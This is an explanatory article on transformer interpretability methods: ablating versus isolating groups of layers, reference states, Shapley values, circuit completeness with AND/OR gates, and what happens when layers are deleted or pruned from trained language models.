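# Which layers of a transformer are enough for a behaviour? Ablation tests, isolation tests and redundancy across layers

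## What does it mean to remove a block of layers, or to keep only that block?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, passes text through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small, 96 in GPT-3). Researchers use two kinds of experiment to investigate which layers produce a given behaviour. In group ablation, they switch off a block of layers, or whatever that block learned in training, and check whether the behaviour disappears. In group isolation, they switch off everything except that block and check whether the behaviour remains. They usually treat ablation as a test of whether the block is necessary and isolation as a test of whether it is sufficient. Both tests depend on what "switching off" means, and it can mean more than one thing.

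### Layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then changes these vectors in turn, using two sublayers. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the last word of a sentence can include information about a name ten words earlier. The other sublayer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a small network that works on each position separately. After the final layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into logits, the raw scores for possible next tokens.

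The running vector at each position is what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. They describe it as a channel that does no processing of its own and through which all the layers communicate. No layer replaces the vector. Each one takes it as input, computes something and adds the result:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

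Here h(l) is the vector that enters layer l, and f_l(h(l)) is everything that layer l adds to it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write this addition as two steps. Attention adds its output to the stream, then the MLP takes the sum as input and adds its own output.

The plus sign is what makes removal a sensible operation. Take a model with three layers, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Its final vector is

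h(3) = h(0) + f_0(h(0)) + f_1(h(1)) + f_2(h(2))

If an experimenter deletes the addition that layer 1 makes, layer 2 still receives the vector h(1), which contains the original token's embedding and layer 0's output. In a network without these additions, each layer receives only the previous layer's output. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) compared the two designs in image recognition by deleting single layers after training. The residual networks withstood the loss, but the plain network did not.

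The terms of the sum are not independent, though. With layer 1 gone, layer 2 receives h(1) instead of h(2), so it adds f_2(h(1)), which may be quite different from f_2(h(2)). *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) therefore predicts that deleting a shallow layer should do more harm than deleting a deep one, because the change reaches every later layer, directly or indirectly. An ablation both removes the deleted layers' additions and changes the additions downstream, and the final score does not separate the two effects.

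### Behaviours and learned behaviours

In these tests, a behaviour is anything that can be measured as a number. The number may be a rate, such as how often a model's answer contains a particular secret word, or a score on a task. Work on small, well-defined skills often uses a difference of logits. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and break off where John is giving something to the other person, so the right continuation is "Mary". The measure was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and a difference of that size amounts to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

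A learned behaviour is a narrower tendency that training added, so seeing it requires a reference model without that training. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026) compares the language model Llama 2 with RankLLaMA, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further, on a narrower task) to rank documents by their relevance to a query. The test used 50 queries, each with 100 candidate documents, only one of them relevant. The paper scores the rankings with NDCG, a measure that reaches 1 when the relevant document always comes first. The base model scored 0.199 and the fine-tuned model 0.911, so the learned behaviour is the gain of 0.712.

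A block's accuracy can mislead badly if we don't subtract the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognise flower species, which raised its accuracy from 78.7% to 99.0%. If keeping only one block of that model gave 80% accuracy, the result would look respectable, but the 1.3-point improvement over the original model would be only about a sixteenth of the gain from fine-tuning.

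The choice of reference model also matters because two models rarely differ in only one respect. Sun and colleagues compare a base model with a version trained to follow instructions, and they state that they do not assume this training changed only one thing. The measure has to separate the behaviour of interest from the training's other effects.

### What takes the place of a removed contribution

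Switching a layer off requires replacing its contribution with something else. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the general operation as running the model on an input x with the chosen component set to some value a, instead of the value it would have computed from x. This replacement value is the reference state, and four kinds are common.

Zero is the simplest. For a whole layer it turns the update into h(l+1) = h(l), which is the same as deleting the layer.

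Replacing a component's output with its average keeps what the component contributes on every input and removes what varies between inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, so the average could still indicate that a name was present, but no longer which name.

The replacement can also come from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving some of its activations (the intermediate values the network computes) and writing them into a run on "The Colosseum is in".

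Finally, the experimenter can restore the layer's weights from before fine-tuning. The layer still works, but without the changes that fine-tuning made.

Each of the four methods introduces its own distortions, and they measure different things. Zeroing the middle layers of RankLLaMA would remove whatever those layers contribute to processing English as well as to ranking. Perlman and colleagues wanted to measure only what fine-tuning a component contributed, so they restored its pre-fine-tuning weights instead.

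Replacing weights also differs from replacing activations in whether the replaced part responds to its new input. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which moves single attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) from a late stage of a model's training into an early one, calls the first a "parameter transplant" and the second an "activation graft". A transplanted head computes a new output from the early model's signals, while a grafted output stays as it was in the late model, whatever the early model feeds into that position.

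### LoRA, or fine-tuning with an off switch

Going back to the old weights is easiest when the fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, so that the layer uses

W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. In RankLLaMA the rank is 32 and the attention matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, so B and A together contain about 262,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. Training starts with B at zero, so BA is also zero and the model begins as an exact copy of the original.

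Setting B to zero in every adapted matrix of a trained layer turns W + BA back into W, which restores the layer exactly as it was before fine-tuning. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, did this to language models that they had trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. They divided the 36 layers into six ranges of six, set B to zero in one range at a time, measured the effect, and restored the trained values before testing the next range.

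The layer's weights return exactly to their original values, but its output may still differ from the original model's because earlier adapted layers change its input.

The same operation works after fine-tuning without adapters, but the experimenter has to keep a copy of the old weights and write them back into the chosen layers. Liao and colleagues call the difference between the new and old weights the fine-tuning delta.

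### The two tests side by side

Suppose an experimenter cuts a model into an early group E, a middle group M and a deep group D, and settles on a reference state. Write v(S) for the strength of the behaviour when only the groups in S are active and the rest are in their reference state. The possible conditions are these:

| Condition | Early | Middle | Deep | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | on | on | on | v(E, M, D) |
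| Ablate early | reference | on | on | v(M, D) |
| Ablate middle | on | reference | on | v(E, D) |
| Ablate deep | on | on | reference | v(E, M) |
| Isolate early | on | reference | reference | v(E) |
| Isolate middle | reference | on | reference | v(M) |
| Isolate deep | reference | reference | on | v(D) |
| Nothing active | reference | reference | reference | v(none) |

Group ablation puts one group into its reference state and leaves all the others as they are. The result is a loss: for the middle group, v(E, M, D) − v(E, D). A group is necessary if its ablation removes the behaviour. Group isolation leaves one group as it is and puts all the others into their reference state, and a group is sufficient if the behaviour survives this. Liao and colleagues express the outcome as the fraction of the full gain that the kept part recovers, which for the middle group is

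[v(M) − v(none)] / [v(E, M, D) − v(none)]

In the RankLLaMA example, where the scale runs from 0.199 to 0.911, a kept group of layers that scored 0.555 would have recovered half of the difference. Most real results fall between none and all of it, so "necessary" and "sufficient" are usually matters of degree.

If the layers are split into only two groups, ablating one group is the same as isolating the other. With three or more groups, the two tests differ. In the three-group case, ablating the middle group leaves two groups running, while isolating it leaves one.

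The meaning of "only that block" depends on the reference state. If the reference state is zero, an isolated middle group receives the bare token vectors and its output goes straight to the unembedding. If the reference state is the old weights, the group sits inside a complete base model, and the experiment tests whether the group's updates are enough given everything the base model can already do. Liao and colleagues include this condition in their definition of recovery, which measures sufficiency relative to the shared pretrained network.

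Some parts may also stay on in every condition. Perlman and colleagues switched only the attention updates on and off and kept the MLP updates on throughout. They measured the gain from a kept group against the untouched base model, so that gain includes whatever the MLP updates contribute.

### Other names for the same tests

Papers seldom use the terms group ablation and group isolation. Perlman and colleagues write "omit" and "keep", and Liao and colleagues write "reversion" and "retention". Ablating each group in turn is a leave-one-out (or leave-one-group-out) test. The "layer-wise adapter removal" in *Frames2LoRA* (2026) is a test of this kind with one layer per group. It sets the LoRA update to zero in one layer at a time and recomputes the score.

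Isolation tests are often described as insertions. Sun and colleagues copy chosen weights from a specialised model into its base model, which they call weight patching. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) uses the term "weight transplant" for moving the fine-tuned weights of the first several layers into the base model. Inserting one group of fine-tuned weights into the base model gives the same network as resetting every other group in the fine-tuned model to its base weights, so both methods are isolation tests with the base weights as the reference state.

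"Knockout" can mean either ablation or isolation. Wang and colleagues use the word for removing any set of components, which sounds like ablation. But they also define what a circuit (a subset of components responsible for a behaviour) computes by knocking out everything outside it, which is isolation. Readers can tell which test a paper ran by checking which components were left on.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda call it "noising" when this breaks a behaviour and "denoising" when it restores one.

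### Where "early" ends and "deep" begins

Papers draw the boundaries between early, middle and deep layers differently because the architecture doesn't define them. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) divides a 32-layer model into thirds. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses a 28-layer model and treats layers 9 to 18 as the middle. Perlman and colleagues define the "mid-network region" as layers 10 to 18 of 32, which is well under half of the layers.

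Other papers set the boundaries by measurement. *Multi-Scale Manifold Alignment for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2025) compared attention patterns, shared information and the results of simple classifiers across layers. It places the breaks in GPT-2 after layers 2 and 8, so the middle stage contains half of the model's layers. It argues that such stages are intrinsic to transformers, but its results put the first break in BERT, which also has 12 layers, after layer 4. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) found a middle region at roughly layers 5 to 19, where a classifier trained on one layer's vectors also worked on many other layers, and treats layers 20 to 31 as late. Dividing a 32-layer model into equal thirds would instead put layer 20 in the middle. Papers also differ in whether they number the first layer 0 or 1, which shifts every boundary by one.

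## Why can ablation and isolation give opposite answers about the same layers?

Ablation measures what a group of layers adds when every other group is active, while isolation measures what it adds when no other group is. The two results differ when the group's contribution depends on which other groups are active, as it often does. The difference is sometimes so large that a group looks irrelevant in one test and like the whole source of the behaviour in the other, even though both results can be correct.

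Research on model inputs has the same split. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) found that 26 methods for explaining predictions all hide parts of the input, and that each is defined by three choices: how to hide a feature, which output to measure, and how to summarise the results. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter companion paper, lists removing one feature at a time and including one feature at a time as separate ways to summarise the results. For layers, ablation and isolation are likewise two summaries of the same scores v(S), with one score for each combination S of active groups.

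### The identity that links the two tests

For a layer group G, write "rest" for all the other groups together. The ablation loss is

A(G) = v(all) − v(rest)

and the isolation gain is

I(G) = v(G) − v(none)

Subtracting the first from the second gives

I(G) − A(G) = v(G) + v(rest) − v(all) − v(none)

The right-hand side equals what G gains alone, plus what the rest gains alone, minus what they gain together. If it is positive, the separate gains add up to more than the joint gain, so G and the rest overlap, and either can supply some of the same behaviour. If it is negative, the joint gain is larger, so each depends on the other. If it is zero, the separate gains add up to exactly the joint gain. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four-term difference but computes it on losses, where lower is better, so its sign is the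 reverse of the one here.

The definition of A(G) contains no measurement of G on its own. Ablating G is the same run as isolating everything else, so for any group

A(G) + I(rest) = v(all) − v(none)

A small ablation loss therefore means that the rest of the model can produce the behaviour nearly as well without G, but it doesn't show how well G could produce it alone.

When the layers are split into two groups, ablating one group is the same run as isolating the other, so applying both tests to each group takes only two partial runs, not four. With three groups, the two tests take six different runs.

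*Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, describes its isolation test as the inverse of ablation because it zeroes every component outside the circuit under test. The two tests zero opposite sets of components, but the result of one doesn't determine the result of the other. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other.

### A worked example

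The invented numbers below describe a fine-tuned model with early (E), middle (M) and deep (D) groups of layers. The score is the percentage of prompts on which the model shows a learned behaviour, and the reference state is the model's weights before fine-tuning.

| Active groups | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| E | 3 |
| M | 80 |
| D | 70 |
| E and M | 84 |
| E and D | 75 |
| M and D | 89 |
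| All | 90 |

These scores give the following results for each group:

| Group | Ablation loss A | Isolation gain I | I − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 90 − 89 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 |
| M | 90 − 75 = 15 | 80 − 2 = 78 | 63 |
| D | 90 − 84 = 6 | 70 − 2 = 68 | 62 |

Someone who ran only the ablations would see the behaviour survive at 75% or more every time, and would naturally conclude that no block matters much. Someone who isolated only the middle group would see 80% and might report that the behaviour sits in the middle layers, without learning that the deep layers can produce nearly as much. Fine-tuning added 88 points, but the three ablation losses add up to only 22 and the three isolation gains add up to 147.

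Ablating M and D together shows why the two tests disagree. The score falls from 90 to 3, a loss of 87 points, while ablating them separately cost 15 and 6 points. The separate losses were small because each group compensated when the other was removed.

Wang and colleagues built this idea into their test for unnecessary parts of a circuit. A component passes if removing it matters after some other set of components has been removed. For most of the attention heads in their GPT-2 circuit, removing the other heads of the same type first was enough. In the invented model, removing M lowers the score by 15 points while D is active, and by 81 points, from 84 to 3, once D is gone.

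The early group, E, shows a limit of the identity, because its gap is zero even though its contribution is not purely additive. E adds 1 point alone and 1 point on top of M and D together, but 4 points on top of M alone and 5 points on top of D alone. Ablation tests E only with every other group on, and isolation tests it only with every other group off, so both miss the larger contributions.

### What else can open a gap

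The scale of the score can change the size of the gap and even its sign. Percentages cannot exceed 100. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Converting the invented scores to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), shows how much this matters. The empty model's 2% becomes −3.9. M alone raises that by 5.3, and D alone raises it by 4.7. If these contributions simply added, M and D together would reach 6.1, or 99.8%. On the percentage scale, D would then add 68 points alone but only 20 on top of M, which would look like heavy overlap even though the two groups did entirely separate work. In the example, M and D together reach only 89%, or 2.1 in log-odds, so they overlap on both scales, but a smaller overlap on the percentage scale might have disappeared in log-odds.

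The two tests can also disagree because isolation, which switches off most of the model or most of what it learned, disturbs the model more than ablating one group does. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only selected sets of components in four language models. In three of them, keeping a larger set preserved the model's prediction less often than keeping a smaller one. Removing a small set from an otherwise intact model did not cause this problem. A low isolation score can therefore mean that G depends on the other groups, or that G received inputs unlike those it received in training.

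If extra components can do harm, one good isolation result may also be a fluke of the particular combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a stricter standard for sufficiency, under which every set that includes the important components must reproduce the model's output. The paper works with very small pieces of weight matrices, so it can't run every possible set, but with three layer groups only four sets include M. In the example, M scores 80 alone, 84 with E, 89 with D and 90 with both, so the score is at least 80 whenever M is on.

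### Necessary, sufficient, both or neither

Each test can come out two ways, which gives four combinations. The cells below treat the results as clear-cut.

| | Isolation preserves the behaviour | Isolation loses the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Ablation removes the behaviour** | Necessary and sufficient: G can produce it and the rest can't | Necessary, not sufficient: G and the rest each fail without the other |
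| **Ablation leaves the behaviour** | Sufficient, not necessary: G can produce it and so can the rest | Neither: the rest can produce it and G alone can't |

Only the first cell supports the unqualified claim that a behaviour sits in G. No group in the invented example falls in that cell, because M and D are sufficient but not necessary, and E is neither.

Clear cases of components that are necessary but not sufficient for a behaviour are common. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, handle the difference between living and non-living things. It ranked the connections between components by importance and replaced the top 20 with their values from a corrupted input. Its measure of the remaining normal behaviour then fell below 0.1 in every model. Yet reproducing the behaviour often took a large, spread-out set of connections,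 far more than the 20 that were enough to break it.

In an older example, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) analysed how well yeast survived ultraviolet light after biologists had knocked out different combinations of five genes (*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*). They had experimental results for 21 of the 32 possible combinations and predicted the rest with a statistical model. In their simplified formula, one gene, RAD18, multiplies every other term. Predicted survival is zero both without RAD18 and with RAD18 alone.

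Philosophers of causation call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient by itself, so that no single one is necessary. If two lamps light a room, for example, switching off either one leaves it lit. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that tests which remove one component at a time systematically miss such causes, and that such redundancy is very common in neural networks.

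Recognising redundancy takes all four scores, though. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose layers each contain eight parallel subnetworks called experts. Removing one particular expert from the first layer cut average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven caused no significant drop. The researchers take this as a sign of redundancy among the experts, but whether they are right depends on v(none), the score with all eight removed. If accuracy collapses in that case, the other seven must have been doing much of the same work as the one. But if removing all eight lowers accuracy no more than removing the one, the other seven contribute nothing and there is no redundancy among them.

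Groups in the last cell, "neither", can still matter to the behaviour. Suppose a behaviour appears only when at least two of three groups are active. It survives ablating any one group, because two remain, but disappears when any one group is isolated. Each group is therefore classed as neither necessary nor sufficient, with a gap I − A of zero, even though the behaviour depends only on these three groups. Ablating pairs of groups would reveal this only in combination with the single ablations, because removing any two groups destroys the behaviour while removing any one leaves it intact.

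### Averaging over every combination

A group's contribution depends on which other groups are present, so one response is to average over the possible combinations. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average amount the score rises when G is added, taken over every order in which the groups can be added one at a time.

Three groups can join in six orders. In the invented example, M joins first in two of them and adds 78 points each time. It joins after E alone once, adding 81, and after D alone once, adding 19. It joins last in the remaining two, adding 15 each time. Its Shapley value is

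(78 + 78 + 81 + 19 + 15 + 15) / 6 = 47.7

The same calculation gives 38.2 for D and 2.2 for E. Apart from rounding, the three values add up to 88, the difference between the full model and the empty one. Neither the ablation losses nor the isolation gains add up to this difference. With three groups, the Shapley value gives equal weight to a group's isolation gain, its ablation loss, and its average gain when added to one other group.

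Researchers have used this calculation at several scales. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides credit among the three inputs to an attention head (its queries, keys and values), which requires only eight combinations, as in the example. Dixit and colleagues calculated Shapley values for all 256 experts in Mixtral. On school maths problems, removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single top expert. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) applies the method to whole layers, shrinking each "absent" layer instead of deleting it. According to the paper, if layers contributed additively, a layer's Shapley value would equal the effect of changing that layer alone, and the extra calculation would be unnecessary.

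Each added layer doubles the number of combinations, so a 32-layer model has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. In *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) reduce this number by varying only a window of neighbouring layers and keeping all the others active. A window of five needs 512 combinations. They also argue that combinations with very few active layers are poor tests, because a model that runs only layers 1 and 8 out of 8 has lost too much of its normal processing. Keeping most layers active is reasonable for their purpose of deciding how many weights to remove from each layer, but it moves the average towards the ablation result. If a layer's substitute lies outside the window, the substitute is always active, so the layer looks unimportant in every combination.

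Even an exact Shapley value does not show why the two tests disagreed. Two more invented models differ from the example, in which M and D overlap. In the first, each group adds its Shapley value whatever else is on. In the second, M and D depend on each other, and the scores are 2 for none, 3 for E, 17 for M, 8 for D, 22 for E and M, 12 for E and D, 89 for M and D, and 90 for all.

| Result for M | M and D overlap | Groups add | M and D depend on each other |
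|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation loss | 15 | 47.7 | 78 |
| Isolation gain | 78 | 47.7 | 15 |
| Shapley value | 47.7 | 47.7 | 47.7 |

The values for D and E are also the same in all three models. To remove the behaviour, someone would need to know which model they had, because disabling M alone leaves 75% in one model and 12% in another.

Kaufman and colleagues add a measure of interaction that distinguishes these cases. It is the average gain from adding two elements together, minus the average gain from adding each one while the other is off. For M and D in the overlapping model, that is 87 − 79.5 − 70 = −62.5, where the negative sign indicates overlap. The interaction is zero in the additive model and +62.5 in the dependent one.

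Aghilar and colleagues object that a single signed number still merges different mechanisms. Their clearest case has three binary inputs and an output that depends on whether the number of ones is odd. The three inputs together determine the output, but no pair carries any information about it. Some standard pairwise scores return zero for every pair, and others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of plus or minus a quarter. They propose recording a component's gain in every context and dividing its largest gain into three parts. The unique part is the smallest gain, the redundant part is the gain when the component acts alone minus the smallest gain, and the synergistic part is the largest gain minus the gain alone. For M, these parts are 15 unique, 63 redundant and 3 synergistic points in the overlapping model, and 15, 0 and 66 in the dependent model.

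One experiment tested all 1,024 on/off combinations of ten attention heads from the GPT-2 circuit that Wang and colleagues had described. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous word, changed the score by −0.02 when it was the only one of the ten active. With the most favourable combination of the others active, it added about 0.44, so an experimenter who tested heads only in isolation would have discarded it.

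### AND, OR and additive gates

Logic gates give a simple picture of these cases. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit using three kinds of connection. In an AND gate, the receiving component responds only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an additive gate, called an ADDER, each input contributes its own share.

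The paper builds AND, OR and additive gates from a small network. Two attention heads, A and B, each output 1 when active and 0 when removed, and a third component, C, receives their sum, x. C acts as an AND gate if it computes ReLU(x − 1) and as an OR gate if it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For the additive gate, B outputs 1.5 instead of 1, and C passes the sum on unchanged.

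The two directions of activation patching give different results on these gates. Noising starts from a clean run, in which A and B are both active, and replaces one activation with its corrupted value, here 0. Denoising starts from the corrupted run, in which both are 0, and restores one clean value. The outputs of C are as follows:

| Gate | Clean run | After noising A | Corrupted run | After denoising A |
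|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

With the AND gate, noising A changes the output, but denoising A has no effect because B is still corrupted. With the OR gate, noising A has no effect because B is still clean, but denoising A fully restores the output. With the additive gate, noising and denoising A both change the output. The results for B are the same as for A in all three cases. Patching C always has an effect, since C feeds the output.

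Noising finds every input to AND and additive gates, and denoising finds every input to OR and additive gates. Heimersheim and Nanda reach the same conclusion, although their OR example twice says "denoising" where it should say "noising". Noising corresponds to ablation and denoising to isolation, with the corrupted run as the reference state. The correspondence is less exact in a deep network, because an activation copied from a clean run already includes the effects of that run's earlier layers.

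A search that removes components one by one relies on noising, so it can miss an input to an OR gate. If it removes input A first, the output doesn't change, so it leaves A out. Removing B then makes the output collapse, so it keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Chen and colleagues found this in ACDC, a widely used search method of this kind. A faster method, EAP, estimates the effect of each connection with all the others left on, and it missed both inputs. Ablating each layer group in turn, and restoring it before the next test, has the same weakness as EAP.

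### Why one set of layers can pass one test and fail the other

The gates also explain why a set of components that looks complete may not be. Researchers call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything else is off, which is an isolation test on the whole circuit. For completeness, Chen and colleagues use an ablation test: removing the circuit from the model should destroy the behaviour. (Wang and colleagues' original definition was more demanding, and required the circuit and the model to behave alike after any further removal.)

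Chen and colleagues derive the smallest set of connections that satisfies each requirement:

- For faithfulness, it contains every input to the AND and additive gates, but only one input to each OR gate.
- For completeness, it contains every input to the OR and additive gates, but only one input to each AND gate.

An OR gate needs only one input to work, so adding a second to an isolated circuit makes no difference. But to disable an OR gate you have to remove all its inputs, whereas removing one is enough to disable an AND gate.

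In the invented model, M is a fairly faithful circuit, since it gives 80% alone compared with the full model's 90%, but it is badly incomplete, since removing it still leaves 75%. A search for the smallest sufficient group could stop at M and miss D.

More than one circuit can reproduce a model's output in isolation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the simplest example, in which two components copy the same input and an OR gate combines them. The first component alone, the second alone, and the two together all reproduce the model's output perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two single-component circuits tie. An experimenter can distinguish the circuits by changing one component and comparing how the model and each circuit respond. If the input is 1 and the first component is set to 0, the model still outputs 1 because the second component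 is unchanged. A circuit that contains only the first component outputs 0, so it can't be the whole mechanism.

Chen and colleagues tested their account on GPT-2 small, running noising and denoising searches on the task of choosing the right name. They classified connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as additive. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component. The results matched what the definitions predict. For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For additive gates, removing a second made the damage considerably worse.

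They also combined the two searches and compared the results with noising alone, on three tasks and with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuits hurt the model more, so these circuits were more complete. They also varied less between random seeds, which fits the idea that a noising search picks one input to each OR gate more or less arbitrarily. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so an isolation test would not have shown that the circuits from noising alone were missing anything.

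It is less clear how these gates map onto real components. In the name task, Chen and colleagues found that OR gates usually span short distances between layers and mostly join heads with the same function, such as several heads that detect repeated patterns. On the same task, Aghilar and colleagues found the strongest redundancy between two heads with different functions, one that detects duplicate words and one that detects repeated patterns. They also found that pairs of heads that suppress the repeated name were more synergistic than redundant. However, the two groups measured different things, since Chen and colleagues removed single connections while Aghilar and colleagues replaced whole heads with their average output.

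Redundancy also complicates comparisons between tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, point out that comparing two circuits only by the components they share gives biased results when some of those components have substitutes. For example, two tasks may both appear to need M when one of them could use D just as well.

Sorting groups into gate types also requires comparable cut-offs for the two tests. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some additive connections will look like AND gates only because the denoising search left them out. Chen and colleagues therefore compare circuits with equal numbers of connections. The same problem arises with layer groups. M has an ablation loss of 15 points and an isolation gain of 78. If an effect has to reach 20 points to count, M passes only the isolation test and looks like an input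 to an OR gate. If the cut-off is 10 points, M passes both tests and looks additive, though its isolation gain is more than five times its ablation loss.

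## What happens when whole layers are deleted from a trained model?

Deleting one middle layer from a trained language model usually does little visible damage, and many models still work after losing several, but deleting the first layer ruins them. In less extreme cases, the result depends heavily on what the experimenter measures, and a layer that hardly matters for trivia questions may be needed for arithmetic. The deletions described here replace a layer's contribution with zero.

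### Deleting or swapping one layer at a time

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested each layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models by deleting it and, separately, by swapping it with the next layer. Without retraining, the altered models' top choice for the next token matched the original model's 72 to 95% of the time.

The first layer was the exception in every model. Deleting or moving it made a model spread its probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, converting raw token vectors into the form that later layers learned to use. The final layers were also sensitive, though swapping the last two left the GPT-2 models' predictions largely unchanged.

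Swapping two adjacent layers away from the ends of the model did less harm than deleting one of them. After a swap, both layers still add to the residual stream, but they compute their additions from different inputs.

### Skipping, shuffling and repeating the middle layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged many layers at once, mainly in Llama 2 7B (32 layers) and the older text model BERT-Large (24 layers). In each test they kept the first and last few layers unchanged and altered how the middle ones ran. They did not retrain Llama 2, and they scored it by its median result on five benchmarks, scaled so that 0 matches random guessing and 1 matches the intact model.

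Skipping the middle layers lowered the score gradually as the number of skipped layers grew. Running them in reverse order, in random order or in parallel did less harm than skipping them. In the parallel version, each middle layer receives the same input, and the layer after them receives the average of their outputs. Feeding that average back through the parallel layers a few times did the least harm.

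Replacing every middle layer with a copy of the centre one did the most damage and quickly reduced the model to guessing. The altered model had as many layers as the original, yet it did far worse than a model with those layers removed. So a model's ability to work without a layer doesn't show that the remaining layers do the same job as that layer. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), the paper's longer preprint, attributes the difference to the model's internal vectors. They still resemble the intact model's vectors after layers are skipped, but repeating one layer pushes them further and further from anything the later layers received in training.

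The preprint also reports similar curves for the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 when plotted against the percentage of layers skipped. Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, fell much faster than scores on common-sense questions, and running layers in parallel was especially damaging. In one example, the model with parallel layers set up the right calculations for the price of three sets of clothes but gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50.

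### Why retraining after deletion changes the question

Engineers delete layers, or "prune" them, to make models cheaper to run. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* reports some of the most striking results. Its method looks for a block whose output is close to its input. For a block of n layers starting at layer l, it computes the angle between the vector that enters and the vector that leaves:

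d = (1/π) arccos[ h(l) · h(l+n) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+n)‖) ]

It averages this distance over many texts, using the last token of each, and deletes the block with the smallest average. An optional final step, called healing, trains the shortened model with LoRA on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

The main test was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. Accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were deleted, then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came after deleting 45 to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing improved these figures only modestly, so the robustness on MMLU does not depend on it.

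Healing helped a simpler method much more. This method deletes the deepest layers except the last one. Without retraining, Llama 2 70B soon fell to near chance on the same questions, but after retraining it scored about as well as the model pruned by the angle method.

A healed model can't show how the original model worked, because retraining has changed the remaining layers. Its success shows that those layers can be trained to work without the deleted block, but not whether they could do so before. Because the two methods scored about the same after healing, the paper argues that healing repairs the join where the block used to be rather than teaching the model new knowledge. This reasonably explains the MMLU results. But repairing the join still changes the computation, and here it nearly erased the difference between deleting two differently chosen blocks, which is the kind of difference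 an ablation test is meant to detect.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) pruned three models and then trained all the remaining weights on GSM8K solutions generated by the unpruned versions.

| Model | Intact | Pruned | Pruned, best score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

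Before retraining, Llama had lost nearly all of its ability. After retraining, it was missing only about a third, so testing only the retrained model would understate the effect of deleting the layers. Retraining also doesn't reliably restore an ability. Mistral 7B reached only 11.3% after retraining, compared with 46.1% when intact.

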